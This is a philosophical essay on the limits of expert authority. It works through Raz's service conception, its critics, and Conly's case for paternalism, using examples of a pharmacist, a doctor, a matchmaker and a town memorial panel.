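# Limits of Expert Authority over Decisions People Should Make for Themselves

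## What it means for an expert to direct a decision

Practical authority is the power to give another person a duty to act by telling them to. An officer has it over a soldier, and a judge has it over a witness. Philosophers have long asked how anyone could rightly hold this power over another adult. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. One old answer is that those who know more should direct those who know less. Doctors, pharmacists and lawyers do know more about a great deal, as perhaps do the AI systems to which people now bring the same questions. But the answer seems right for some decisions and badly wrong for others, as the following four cases show.

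A pharmacist works out the dose of a drug from a patient's weight, her kidney function and the other medicines she takes. The patient wants the drug to work without poisoning her and has no other preference about the dose.

A doctor and a patient must choose between two operations. One will probably help the patient live longer, while the other will probably leave her walking better.

A matchmaker predicts which marriages will be happy, and she has been right more often than the couples themselves. She tells two people who want to marry that each would be happier with someone else.

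A town has lost people in a flood and has money for one memorial. A panel of historians and sculptors thinks one of the two designs is clearly better. Suppose such panels usually judge well.

### Advice, directives, threats and persuasion

When the doctor says "have the first operation", she could be doing several things. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, defines a command as something a speaker says with the open intention of thereby putting the hearer under an obligation. A directive, in the sense that matters for expert authority, is likewise an instruction meant to settle what someone is to do. Doctors normally give advice instead, which a patient may weigh and reject, and Owens calls talk of "doctor's orders" a "grumpy metaphor".

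A patient can still have a duty to do what her doctor advises. She may have promised her insurer that she would, or she may owe it to her family to stay healthy. But then the duty comes from the promise or the family. The doctor can point out the duty but cannot create it by giving advice. Nor can the doctor order the patient to follow the advice unless, Owens adds, both of them are in the army.

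Threats can also be phrased as commands. A bank robber who tells the cashier to hand over the money gives her an excellent reason to do it, but he doesn't claim that she has a duty to obey. A matchmaker who threatened to ruin the couple's reputation unless they parted would likewise be giving them a reason without appealing to a duty, even if her forecast were sound. Physical force is even further from authority. In an example from Raz, cited in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011), someone who knocks out and locks up the carriers of a dangerous disease may be justified but exercises no authority over them, because authority involves an appeal to a duty to obey.

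Persuasion relies on the hearer's own judgement. Owens describes a boss who could order an employee to do an unpleasant job but instead explains that the job needs doing and that the employee is the best person for it, leaving him to draw the conclusion. The panel persuades the town if it shows residents how each stone will look after fifty winters and they change their minds.

Even if the patient has the same operation either way, it matters whether the expert commands or advises, because Owens argues that this affects who must answer for the decision. On this account, a command transfers responsibility for the act, while a request or a piece of advice at most spreads it. A soldier ordered to confiscate a car can send the angry owner to the officer who gave the order, but a man who spends the day helping a friend move house, at the friend's request, still has to face the family he left at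 home. The transfer has limits, since nobody escapes blame for an atrocity by pointing to orders, and Owens grants that some will doubt whether a declaration can move blame at all. Even they can accept that a patient who follows advice, unlike one who obeys a command, has made a choice that she can be asked to explain.

Deference, which means taking another's judgement in place of one's own, lies between weighing advice and obeying an order. The pharmacist's patient probably defers, since she cannot check the arithmetic and doesn't try. Owens likewise observes that a patient who follows a doctor's advice lets the doctor make the decision, although the doctor commands nothing and the patient isn't obeying. So an expert who had no right to a decision can end up making it simply because the person entitled to make it handed it over. Whether the expert may take a decision that nobody handed over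 is a separate question.

### Epistemic and practical authority

The word "authority" has two senses here, and arguments about experts go wrong when they switch from one to the other. An epistemic authority is a source whose word gives others strong reason to believe something, but it has no power to impose duties. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) gives the examples of an oncologist who says that a patient has cancer and an attorney who says that a client should settle a lawsuit. The attorney is the more instructive example because her statement is about what the client should do, yet it is still only a reason to believe something. Himma contrasts these experts with a sergeant who tells a soldier to march and a judge who tells a witness to answer, whose words are reasons to act.

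Himma argues that the authority to command and the authority of an expert can each exist without the other. A sergeant can have the authority to order a march without any special insight into whether marching is a good idea, and an oncologist remains an authority on cancer however many patients ignore her recommendations and die. This argument is about concepts, so it leaves open whether knowledge can help justify a right to command. Being a child's parent is also different from having authority over the child, yet most people think that the first helps justify the second. Himma notes that Raz ties an authority's legitimacy to how well it knows what its subjects ought to do.

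"Legitimate" has two relevant meanings. The sociologist Max Weber used it to describe what people under a ruler believe. As Cyr (2015) explains in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, Weber held that people may obey out of habit or convenience, but that an order lasts better when they believe it is binding. He called this belief legitimacy. Political philosophers mostly use "legitimate" to mean morally justified, and call an authority that people merely obey and believe in a *de facto* authority (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Authority*, 2004, revised 2025).

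If everyone in a village marries as the matchmaker says and thinks she is entitled to tell them whom to marry, her authority is legitimate in Weber's sense. This does not show that it is legitimate in the philosophers' sense, because the whole village could be mistaken about what she may demand. The question of expert authority is about legitimacy in this second sense.

### Right reason and preemption

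An expert's advantage, if she has one, is that she is more likely to be right about what the reasons that apply to a person support, whether or not that person sees it. This is usually called right reason. A patient on the wrong dose has a reason to change it even if she has never heard of the interaction that is harming her.

Right reason doesn't depend on a particular moral theory. A utilitarian will say that the reasons come down to welfare, a Kantian will put duties first, and a religious believer may look to what God commands. The term requires only that a person can be wrong about what she has most reason to do, which all of them accept. Right reason also need not match self-interest. Cyr cites Raz's remark that a military commander should put the country's defence above the interests of the soldiers, who are supposed to rank the two in the same order. Whether the patient has more reason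 to choose a longer life or the ability to walk may depend on what she has built her life around. If so, a doctor who knows only the survival tables doesn't yet know which choice right reason supports.

In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz describes a young man called Aaron, who has a reason to visit his grandmother because she is in hospital. He visits her, but only because he hopes to run into a woman he has a crush on. In Raz's terms, Aaron *conforms* to his reason, since he does what it supports, but he does not *comply* with it, since he doesn't act for that reason. Hershovitz and Raz both think Aaron has reason to comply as well. Conforming seems to be all anyone could want with the dose, but with a marriage it is less clear that ending up with the right spouse is all that matters.

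An authority's directive is supposed to bring people closer to right reason by replacing some of their own reasons rather than just adding to them. Raz calls this preemption. Danaher (2013), in *Joseph Raz*, explains it with two farmers who want to divide a plot of land they own together. They agree that the division should be fair, but not on which principle of fairness should decide it. Suppose one argues from the work each has put in and the other from the size of their families. They take the dispute to an arbitrator, who makes a ruling.

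The arbitrator's ruling helps the farmers only if it replaces their own arguments. If each farmer merely weighs it alongside his old arguments, the dispute remains unsettled and they have one more thing to disagree about. An arbitrator who merely told them to consult the principles of fairness would be no more useful. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's remark that such a decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others". Cyr also points out that the arbitrator has already weighed the work and the families, so a farmer who adds them to the ruling counts them twice.

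On Raz's analysis, the arbitrator's ruling is both an ordinary reason to divide the land as he says and a reason not to act on certain other reasons. So the farmer may go on thinking that the arbitrator got it wrong, but he may not move the fence. Cyr takes this kind of case, where the subject's own view of the merits goes against the directive, to be the one that matters most to Raz, since obeying is hardly a puzzle when one already agrees or has no opinion.

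A person can have a reason not to act on good reasons. Star and Delmas give the example of a speed limit. A driver who judged the safe speed for herself on every stretch of road would probably do worse over the years than one who followed the signs. A sign will sometimes be wrong, as on an empty morning, but that counts little against following it, because the comparison is between two policies over time. The same holds for experts. A matchmaker may still be a better guide than the couples themselves, even if one of her matches ended in divorce.

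### Jurisdiction

Preemption is rarely total. An officer's order to take a car excludes from the soldier's deliberation the inconvenience to the motorist and the bad feeling the army will cause, because weighing those was the officer's job. If the owner will die unless he can drive to a hospital, the order doesn't exclude that fact. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but the manager may have no power to override the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

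Such limits define an authority's jurisdiction, the range of people and matters over which its directives are binding. Outside that range, a directive creates no duty, however wise it is. A manager cannot direct the employees of the firm next door, even if she understands their work better than their own manager does.

The Jewish Journal recounts a dispute from fifteenth-century Italy over the limits of a father's authority. A father had pressured his son into swearing that he would never choose a wife without his father's permission. Rabbi Joseph Colon Trabotto, a leading scholar of Italian Jewry, considered the oath and whether the duty to honour one's parents extends to the choice of a spouse. He ruled that it doesn't, and that the son could marry whomever he chose. He argued partly that marriage is itself a religious commandment, and that, according to the Talmud, children should ignore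 a parent's request to violate the Torah.

Authority over a single case can also be divided. Suppose the officer orders the soldier to confiscate a car but lets him choose which one. Owens says the officer is then fully responsible for there being a confiscation, and the soldier for the choice of car. If the soldier chooses stupidly, the owner may complain to him. The doctor and her patient can divide their case similarly. The doctor settles which operations are feasible. If the patient's heart would not survive one of three operations, the patient's wish for it doesn't make it an option. It doesn't follow that the doctor may choose between the other two.

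The line between what an expert should judge and what the person affected should decide is not always clear. A surgeon who calls an operation "not feasible" may mean that it cannot work, or she may mean that one patient in five dies on the table and she thinks that risk is too high. The second meaning includes a judgement about what is worth risking, which is arguably the patient's to make. An expert can make such a judgement for someone else without noticing, simply by how she draws up the options.

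### If the expert is right

Many objections to expert rule are about bad experts. The doctor may be tired, the matchmaker may take a commission, and a panel member may have gone to art school with one of the sculptors. These are good reasons to refuse direction, but they don't apply when the expert is honest and competent. The remaining question is what could still make it wrong for such an expert to decide, if the expert is more likely to be right.

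The four cases suggest that an expert can know better and still lack the authority to decide. It seems unobjectionable for the pharmacist to set the dose but outrageous for the matchmaker to forbid the wedding, even if her advantage in knowledge over the couple is as large as the pharmacist's over the patient. Perhaps we react this way only because we find it hard to believe that a matchmaker could know that much. If the reaction persists even when we assume she does, it needs an explanation, and there are four main views of what that explanation is.

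Raz sets two conditions for legitimate authority, and the second excludes decisions where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. A more permissive view holds that better judgement is enough, so anyone who would reliably bring people closer to acting as reason requires may direct them, in both marriage and medicine. Himma and the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose position Star and Delmas set out, hold that expertise alone gives no one a right to command others, even about the dose of a medicine. The last view holds that a community must make some public choices for itself, such as those about a memorial. It draws on Cyr's claim that certain institutions embody a collective identity as well as serving a practical function.

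## Authority that ends where deciding for oneself matters more

Raz calls his theory the service conception because it holds that an authority must serve the reasons its subjects already have. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Twenty years later, in *The Problem of Authority*, he changed parts of it and defended it against some critics.

Raz's theory addresses the moral problem of what could justify submitting to another person's will. It also addresses what Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, calls a theoretical problem, which is how anyone could create a duty merely by expressing an intention to create it. Raz replies that one person has authority over another if and only if there are sufficient reasons for the second to be under duties at the first one's say-so. He admits that this leaves open when such reasons exist, or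 whether they ever do, and the rest of the theory tries to answer those questions.

### Helping people do what they already have reason to do

Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on "reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". The pharmacist should set the dose by facts about the patient, not by which tablets the shop needs to sell before they expire.

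An authority's decisions can serve its subjects' reasons indirectly. Raz lets an authority consider the needs of a bureaucracy, for instance, provided that it acts mainly on the reasons of the people it directs. A hospital pharmacy may refuse to dispense half-tablets, even to a patient who would ideally take half a tablet, because staff who cut tablets all day make mistakes. The pharmacy's routines matter to the patient only because they help her get the right drug.

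A pharmacist could satisfy the dependence thesis and still be bad at her job. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) describes the thesis as requiring that directives come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the subject's reasons, and such attempts can fail. Raz therefore adds a test of results, the normal justification thesis. In his 1986 wording, one person normally has authority over another if the other is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons himself. The directives themselves don't count among those reasons. If they did, every order would pass the test, because treating an order as binding helps people do what it says.

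The 2006 version says the subject must "conform" better to her reasons, while the earlier version said "comply". Kirby explains that authority cannot improve compliance in the strict sense, because a patient who takes forty milligrams because the pharmacist told her to is not acting on the facts about her kidneys, which she may not know.

Suppose the pharmacist picks the right dose nine times in ten, while patients choosing for themselves would pick it six times in ten. The matchmaker is right about marriages seven times in ten, and couples are right five times in ten. Both experts satisfy the normal justification thesis.

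Suppose people follow the pharmacist's and the matchmaker's advice, each question has only two answers (raise the dose or leave it, marry or part), and experts and laypeople make their mistakes independently. Among 100 patients, the pharmacist will correct about 36 who would have chosen wrongly and mislead about 6 who would have chosen rightly, so 30 more will end up on the right dose. Among 100 couples, the matchmaker will correct almost as many mistakes, 35, but introduce 15, for a gain of 20. The 15 couples she misleads don't defeat her claim to authority, just as an occasional wrong sign doesn't deprive speed limits of theirs.

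Even if the couple agreed beforehand to follow a matchmaker who does no better than a coin toss, their consent would not give her authority over them. Kirby explains that, on Raz's view, consent generally cannot justify an authority that fails the service conception's other tests. It can help in marginal cases, where an authority falls just short and the loyalty or sense of community that people express by consenting makes up the difference.

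### Reasons not to act on reasons

An authority that passes the tests can preempt its subjects' own reasons. It does so by giving them an exclusionary reason, which Raz defines as "a second order reason to refrain from acting for some reason".

Ordinary reasons are weighed against each other, but Raz says exclusionary reasons prevail "not by weight but by kind". A binding directive about a patient's dose excludes the patient's dislike of nausea from the decision, however strong that dislike is. Outside its scope, the directive cannot override even a trivial consideration.

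The exclusion applies only to acting on her nausea, so the patient may think about it as much as she likes. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, points out that this thinking no longer has any practical use, so the theory seems at least to permit her to stop thinking about it. Kirby notes that a directive doesn't exclude the reasons for following it. A patient who takes the tablet because she wants to get well hasn't disobeyed anyone.

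Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. One member has no opinion about inflatable slides, but she still has a reason to obey, because she wants the club to run well and the board is better placed than she is to manage the marina. Her reason is what Raz calls content-independent, since she would have had the same reason to go along with the board if it had decided to allow slides.

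A directive differs from an expert's argument most clearly in being content-independent. An argument for a high dose cannot also support a low one. But if the pharmacist has authority over the dose, her directive would bind the patient to whichever dose she chose, within limits, and the patient would not need to understand the reasons for it.

### When deciding matters more than being right

If the normal justification thesis were the only condition on authority, the matchmaker would have the authority to call off the wedding. The 2006 article adds a second, the independence condition, under which an authority's directives bind only on matters where "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself".

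Kirby thinks the main purpose of this condition is to protect autonomy. Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world". Their choices of projects, commitments, causes and relationships partly determine what is valuable for them. These are the choices people are most likely to have reason to make for themselves, even if someone else would choose better.

Marriage shows how a decision can create value as well as find it. Before the wedding, a woman may have no more reason to move abroad for this man's job than for any other friend's. Marrying him gives her one. A matchmaker may correctly predict how happy the two of them will be, but by marrying they also take on commitments that will shape what each of them has reason to do for decades. If the matchmaker decides for them, she chooses the central commitments of other people's lives. A patient who takes forty milligrams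 of a drug instead of fifty makes no such commitment, so she loses little or nothing by letting the pharmacist choose the dose, and she gains a better chance of getting well.

The independence condition can exclude the matchmaker even if she is as accurate as the pharmacist. Suppose she is right nine times in ten, as he is, while the couples are still right five times in ten. In a hundred cases, she now corrects 45 mistakes and introduces five, a net gain of 40 compared with the pharmacist's 30. Judged by results alone, she would have a stronger claim to authority than the pharmacist. But a better forecast does not reduce what the couple lose when someone else makes the choice.

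Raz's condition can exclude the matchmaker's authority, but it depends on a comparison that could in principle favor her. If she knew that one partner would end up killing the other, avoiding that marriage would presumably matter more than choosing it freely. Raz specifies which two things to compare but gives no scale for comparing them, and finding one is a hard problem in itself.

It is also unclear how far the comparison depends on what the person herself cares about. In Placani's yacht club example, a member who is indifferent to water toys easily meets the independence condition. If she did care about them, and if deciding about the rule were an important exercise of her autonomy, the condition might fail. On Raz's view, however, people's own attitudes don't settle the matter, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. A woman who has obeyed her father for so long that she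 has no wish to choose her own husband may still have good reason to make that choice herself. For Raz, her indifference would be evidence about how much the choice matters, but it could be misleading.

Keeping the two conditions separate lets us grant the expert her full accuracy and still ask whether the decision is hers to make. If autonomy is among the reasons that apply to a person, the normal justification thesis seems able to exclude the matchmaker without a second condition, since a couple who marry on command already fail to conform to one of their reasons. But then "right seven times in ten" would no longer describe her, because that figure measures only whether the marriages turn out happy, not whether the couples chose them.

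Under the independence condition, the couple can still ask for the forecast, worry about it, put off the wedding for a year and then go ahead. They have no duty to part because the expert told them to. Placani notes that Raz later said meeting both conditions is not always sufficient for authority, and that other moral considerations may also matter.

### Why the same expert binds some people and not others

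Applying the conditions means comparing an authority with a particular person on a particular matter, so the same body can have authority over one of its subjects but not another. Quigley calls such authority piecemeal and considers the idea one of Raz's main innovations.

Raz's example in *The Morality of Freedom* is a pharmacologist. Most people do better by following the law on which drugs are safe than by working it out themselves. But a pharmacologist with a rare illness, deciding whether to take a drug the law forbids, may do better by judging the drug herself. If so, the law has no authority over her on that question. It may still bind her like everyone else on most other things it regulates, because she is not an expert on them.

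The same is true of the pharmacist, who is right nine times in ten. She has authority over a patient who would be right six times in ten, but not over a patient with the same disease who is a kidney specialist and would be right nineteen times in twenty.

An expert's authority over the same patient can also vary with the question being decided. Suppose the patient is dying and the drug is for pain. A higher dose will make her more comfortable but too drowsy to talk to her children. The pharmacist still knows better than she does which doses would stop her breathing. But the choice among the safe doses is about how to spend the last weeks of her life, so under the independence condition it is probably hers to make. It would therefore be a mistake to sort whole subjects, such as medicine and marriage, into those where experts have authority and those where people should decide for themselves.

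Philosophical anarchists argue that no state can give all its citizens a general duty to obey. Raz's piecemeal view lets him agree that there is no general obligation to obey the law, while holding that a decent state may still have authority over many people about many things, and much more over some people than over others.

The view exempts people who would do better on their own, which is a drawback because many people wrongly think they would. A patient who has read three articles about her drug may feel as qualified as the kidney specialist. On Raz's theory, the pharmacist still has authority over her if she would in fact do worse by herself, however confident she is.

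Coordination also narrows the exemptions from legal authority. Quigley says law can help people conform to their reasons in two ways. Legislators may know more than citizens, and law lets everyone act on the assumption that others will comply. People who know more than legislators still benefit from coordination as much as everyone else. A pharmacologist who is also a brilliant driver still has reason to stop at red lights, because other drivers expect her to. The dose and the wedding involve hardly any coordination, so any authority the pharmacist or matchmaker has must rest almost entirely on knowing better. That makes these cases a purer test of expertise than most laws.

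### Substantive limits on jurisdiction

A frequent complaint about the service conception is that it justifies too much. Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, examines two versions. Himma objects that the theory sets no substantive limits on the matters an authority may decide. Tucker thinks this fails because, on his reading, Raz does set such limits on jurisdiction, "albeit reluctantly and equivocally". Hershovitz's complaint, about rational and expert dictators, concerns the procedure by which an authority decides. Tucker finds this complaint stronger, but thinks Hershovitz should have aimed it at the jurisdictional limits, where it has more force than against the normal justification thesis.

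Tucker seems right about the first version. Showing that the matchmaker passes the normal justification thesis establishes only that she meets one of two conditions. A reader might overlook the other condition because the 1986 formula that most people quote leaves it out, and the later formula doesn't list the matters it protects.

Critics of Raz can still make a weaker objection. The handbook chapter *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* examines the independence condition, which it describes as giving priority to living "by one's own lights", and concludes that Raz raises but does not answer the question of where legitimate political authority ends. This is compatible with Tucker's claim, because a theory can imply that a boundary lies somewhere between the dose and the wedding without determining which side a compulsory seat belt or a ban on smoking falls on.

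Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has a similar idea of jurisdiction. Suppose a statute lets a tribunal fix the rent of furnished flats. If it sets the rent too low, it has made a mistake within its jurisdiction, and traditionally the ruling binds the landlord unless he has a right of appeal. If it fixes the rent of an unfurnished flat, it has acted outside its jurisdiction and its ruling binds nobody, even if the rent is fair. On a Razian reading, an agency's jurisdiction is the scope of its legitimate authority. A court can enforce that limit by checking whether the decision was the agency's to make, without judging whether the agency decided well.

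The legal version also has a difficulty that Raz's theory shares. Somebody has to decide whether a flat with one chair and a broken lamp is furnished. If the tribunal has the last word, it can extend its own power by ruling that unfurnished flats are furnished. If the court has the last word, it will sometimes have to go through the same evidence as the tribunal. A surgeon who decides which operations are "feasible" can extend their own power in the same way as the tribunal.

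The analogy is limited because a statute sets the same legal boundary for every landlord, whereas in Raz's theory the boundary depends on each subject's reasons. A tribunal could therefore act within its statutory powers and still lack legitimate authority over some of the people before it, and a court would not discover this by applying the statute.

### Knowing whom to obey

If authority varies by person and by matter, people need some way to find out who has it. Raz adds the requirement that a body has authority over people only if they can know that it meets the two conditions, "because to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby and Placani both quote his reasoning, which is that authority exists to help people conform to reason, and that they can't reliably do so by obeying if their beliefs about whom to obey are haphazard. For example, a patient who chooses a pharmacist by the colour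 of her coat may pick a competent one over a quack, but only by luck.

An obvious objection is that checking an authority repeats the work the authority was supposed to save. The patient would apparently have to know the right doses to tell whether the pharmacist chooses them better than she would, and if she knew them, she wouldn't need a pharmacist.

The objection confuses checking a judge with checking each judgement. The patient can check the pharmacist without redoing any calculations, by finding out how many earlier patients recovered and how many were poisoned. Twenty past cases would tell her a good deal. A pharmacist who is right nine times in ten will typically get eighteen of them right, and one who is right six times in ten would do that well less than once in two hundred tries. The patient can also rely on a licensing board that has looked at far more cases. Raz asks only for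 an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter, so a remedy for hay fever needs less checking than chemotherapy.

Track records are less helpful for judging the matchmaker. If she is right seven times in ten, she will typically be right about fourteen marriages out of twenty, but someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about one time in seventeen. A longer record would help, but each marriage takes years to judge. Nobody will ever learn how happy the couples she parted would have been. And people who agree on all the facts of a marriage may disagree about whether it was happy. Placani raises a similar objection to Raz's account in general, arguing that right reason can be so vague that a subject cannot settle whether an authority has brought her closer to it. This objection seems serious for marriages and memorials, but much less so for doses.

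An expert's record of correct answers can't show that the independence condition is met, because that condition is about how much it matters who decides. But people can judge this without repeating the expert's work. A couple can see that their marriage is theirs to choose without knowing whether it will be happy. Placani worries that the value of deciding for oneself and the value of deciding correctly may be incommensurable, so that the subject can't tell which is greater. If that happens often, many claims to authority will be unknowable, and on Raz's theory the experts who make them will have no authority.

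Placani also makes a more basic objection, based on Raz's own distinction between believing something and accepting it. Accepting a claim means thinking one has sufficient reason to act as if it were true. In an example Placani takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a man believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't accept that it is until he has checked, because he is about to climb it. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis shows only that people would do better if they acted as if somebody had authority. That is a reason to accept that the authority is legitimate, but knowability requires a reliable belief that it is.

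This objection seems weaker than the other two. Raz could answer that, other moral considerations aside, legitimacy consists in meeting the conditions, so someone who reliably believes they are met needs no further belief. To reject this answer, one has to hold that having authority involves more than being someone whom others would do well to treat as having it. Some philosophers do hold that, but then they are objecting to the service conception as a whole, and their objection has little to do with what people can know.

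### When the subject knows something the expert doesn't

Quigley finds a harder problem. A good record shows that the pharmacist is usually right, but not that she is right today, and a patient who is no expert may happen to know something that bears on today's case. Quigley calls this accidental expertise.

Quigley's main example is a pandemic in which a government has divided the country into districts and banned travel between them. Waivers exist but, for good reasons, take time. A woman's relative lives a few streets away in another district, has an unrelated illness and lacks proper care, and the woman is confident that she could help. She knows less about pandemics than the government and accepts its authority over travel restrictions. On the theory as stated, the rule excludes her reasons for crossing the boundary, but Quigley thinks it obvious that she should cross anyway. The government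 may have had excellent grounds for putting a boundary somewhere, but it had little reason to think that this woman and her relative should be on opposite sides of it.

Raz exempts people from authority in fields where they are experts. That exemption doesn't cover someone who knows one relevant fact but isn't an expert in any field. Raz also can't easily say that authority lapses whenever there is good reason to disobey, because he holds that people should follow a legitimate authority's directives even when it makes mistakes. Quigley argues that an authority that lapsed whenever it erred would be trivial.

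If the exemption were widened to cover anyone with special information, everyone would have to ask, in each case, how good their information is and whether it outweighs the directive. Exclusionary reasons were supposed to make this deliberation unnecessary. Quigley concludes that three parts of the theory are incompatible: authority is piecemeal, its directives exclude competing reasons, and people can know when they are under it.

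Quigley would replace the exclusion with habitual obedience, an automatic disposition to do what a decent legal system says. A person trains this habit over time, and it switches off when something about the situation looks badly wrong. It saves time and guards against bias, much as deference does, but unlike an exclusionary reason, it doesn't need a boundary that can be stated in advance. Quigley leaves open whether the result still counts as authority.

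His argument is about law, and it has less force against an expert who deals with one person at a time. Laws must be crude for millions of people to follow them, but a pharmacist can fit the dose to the patient. A patient who notices that her file omits a rash she once got from a related drug can tell the pharmacist before she takes anything. The woman at the district boundary has no comparable way to tell the government about her relative in time. But the same problem arises whenever an expert is hard to reach or has stopped listening. It is worse with the matchmaker, because only the two people in a marriage know most of what matters in it. That problem would remain even for someone who thought the matchmaker's record excellent and saw no special value in choosing one's own spouse.

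### Whether the subject has to believe it

Suppose a patient has every opportunity to check the pharmacist's record but refuses to believe it is any good. Does the pharmacist have authority over her?

Placani reads the knowability condition as requiring that subjects be *able* to find out, through reasonable inquiry, that an authority is legitimate, so the stubborn patient is still bound by the pharmacist's authority. Kirby thinks Raz's words suggest a stronger requirement, that subjects actually and reliably believe the authority is legitimate. In that case, the pharmacist has no authority over the patient who doubts it, however foolish her reasons.

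Kirby argues that Raz needs two conflicting answers to whether an authority binds only those who believe it is legitimate. Raz says that obeying an authority preserves a person's self-reliance because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to obey, just as she does when she keeps a promise or takes advice. That is true only if she has made the judgement. A patient bound by an expert she rejects is not relying on herself in any sense. But Raz also defends perfectionist government, which promotes good ways of living even when some citizens have false beliefs about what is good. If authority required belief, these citizens could escape a government's authority by failing to see that it was right. Kirby concludes that Raz must choose between the two answers.

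Whether authority requires belief or only available facts matters a good deal to anyone who wants the service conception to protect people from overbearing experts. If it requires belief, an expert can have authority only over people who accept that the expert knows better and that the matter is one for experts. If it requires only that the facts be available, an expert can have authority even over people who sincerely deny it, on every matter that the independence condition doesn't reserve for them. Only that condition would then prevent a matchmaker with a good enough record from having authority over the couple.

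## The case that better judgement is enough

Someone could accept Raz's account of how an authority helps its subjects and still reject the independence condition. The normal justification thesis would then be the only test of legitimate authority, for decisions about marriage as well as medicine. Deciding for oneself would still have value, but mostly because of its effects.

The best argument for this view is that bad decisions can reduce people's later freedom. Suppose the patient overrules the pharmacist, takes the dose she prefers and destroys her kidneys. She will now need dialysis three days a week, and she may have to give up her job and most of the travelling she had planned. She has lost far more autonomy than she exercised in choosing the dose. So anyone who values autonomy over a whole life seems to have a reason to let the pharmacist decide.

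The philosopher Conly's book *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends a view of this kind. She points out that people who are addicted, bankrupt or too poor to retire are not free to do much of what they want either. In her view, no area of choice is off limits to interference in principle, and whether to interfere depends only on the benefits and drawbacks.

### Coercion that serves a person's own goals

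Conly begins with interference that nearly everyone accepts. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he won't believe a warning, she would pull his arm away. Less dramatically, a patient who has researched her symptoms for weeks still can't buy a prescription drug until a doctor agrees, and there is no popular movement to change this. We usually justify such interference by saying that the person doesn't know the facts or can't reason about them. Conly replies that ignorance and incompetence come in degrees, and that ordinary adults have a good deal of both.

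Her evidence comes from psychology and behavioural economics. People are more likely to choose a medical procedure when they hear that it has a 20 per cent chance of success than when they hear that it has an 80 per cent chance of failure. They think they are less likely than other people to be struck by lightning. Employees tend to stay in a pension plan if their company enrols them automatically, and tend not to join if they have to sign up, although almost all of them want a decent income when they retire. Smokers reason that because their first ten cigarettes did them no harm, another ten years of smoking won't either.

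Conly argues that education doesn't prevent mistakes like these, because most smokers already know the dangers. About a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, though the proportion has since fallen a good deal without a ban, which weakens this example. She also rejects the "nudges" of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who would steer people towards good choices while leaving every option open, for instance by making the pension plan the default. She thinks nudging manipulates people and still lets them ruin themselves. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much people can borrow.

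She sets four conditions for such a ban. The activity has to conflict with people's own long-term goals. The ban has to achieve its further purpose as well as stop the activity, so a ban on cupcakes is pointless if people eat layer cake instead. Its benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks, including the resentment it causes. And it has to be more efficient than the alternatives, such as education or a tax.

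Conly's easiest case is New York City's 2008 ban on added trans fats in restaurants. These fats greatly increase the risk of heart disease. The city had spent a year asking restaurants to give them up, with no overall effect. The ban cut the share of restaurants using them from half to under 2 per cent. Cooks could substitute other fats without spoiling the taste, so diners lost nothing they wanted.

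Strictly speaking, this is an argument for coercion, which is different from practical authority. Conly would often rather stop companies from making cigarettes than order anyone not to smoke. She also denies that some people reason better in general and should rule the rest, because everyone has the same biases. She thinks a legislator can judge a mortgage better than the buyer can, because the legislator isn't daydreaming about parties in the new house. That is a reason to give the decision to someone who isn't tempted, and that could be the buyer herself a month earlier. The pharmacist's advantage lasts longer, because the patient won't know more pharmacology on a calmer day.

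### Experts on means and experts on ends

A cardiologist can tell a man what fried breakfasts are doing to his arteries, but not how much eating them with his brother every Sunday is worth to him. Conly accepts most of this objection. She thinks a paternalist should help people reach the goals they already have, not impose better ones. A review of her book, *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her position as "means-only paternalism".

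Robert Sugden and Paul Slovic, two critics of paternalism whom Conly discusses, doubt that people have stable preferences for paternalists to serve, because their choices depend so much on how the options are presented. Conly answers that this instability mostly affects how people pursue their goals, rather than the goals themselves. A clever description may change somebody's mind about a mortgage, but it won't persuade them that homelessness is satisfactory.

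She seems right that people have stable goals, but in most hard decisions those goals conflict. The patient choosing between two operations wants both to live a long time and to walk. Her doctor can know this without knowing how many years she would give up to be able to climb her own stairs. The trans-fat ban avoided this problem because nobody had to give anything up, but a motorcycle ban would not.

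Conly's own argument makes this problem worse. Normally we learn how a person ranks her goals by watching what she chooses. If bias distorts choices as much as Conly says, those choices give the expert poor evidence of what people value.

She can partly answer this by looking at what people want when they aren't tempted. Someone writes a sensible shopping list at home and then smells cupcakes. Smokers typically wish they had never started. The list and the regret are evidence that these people want something different from what they do. A patient facing a single operation has no such record. The doctor can ask her on a calm day what she cares about most, but once she has ranked a longer life against the use of her legs, she has more or less made the decision herself.

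It is also hard to keep other people's values out of paternalistic laws. Conly admits that America's marijuana laws have cost a great deal and achieved little, but she denies that they count against paternalism. She thinks they came from a false belief that users became violent, and later from moral disapproval of drugs, with little attention to the users' own goals. She may well be right, but legislators who pass a law out of disapproval will usually say, and may believe, that they are protecting people from themselves.

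### Mill on who knows a person best

John Stuart Mill, whom Conly considers the most important opponent of paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or, even if true, misapplied. Mill allowed people to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge he doesn't know is broken. Otherwise they could warn him and argue with him, but they could not compel him for his own good.

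Conly replies that people can know their circumstances and still act badly on them. Mill assumed that unhappy people who are free to change will do so. She thinks he underestimated inertia, and that people often keep doing what makes them miserable while wondering why life hasn't improved.

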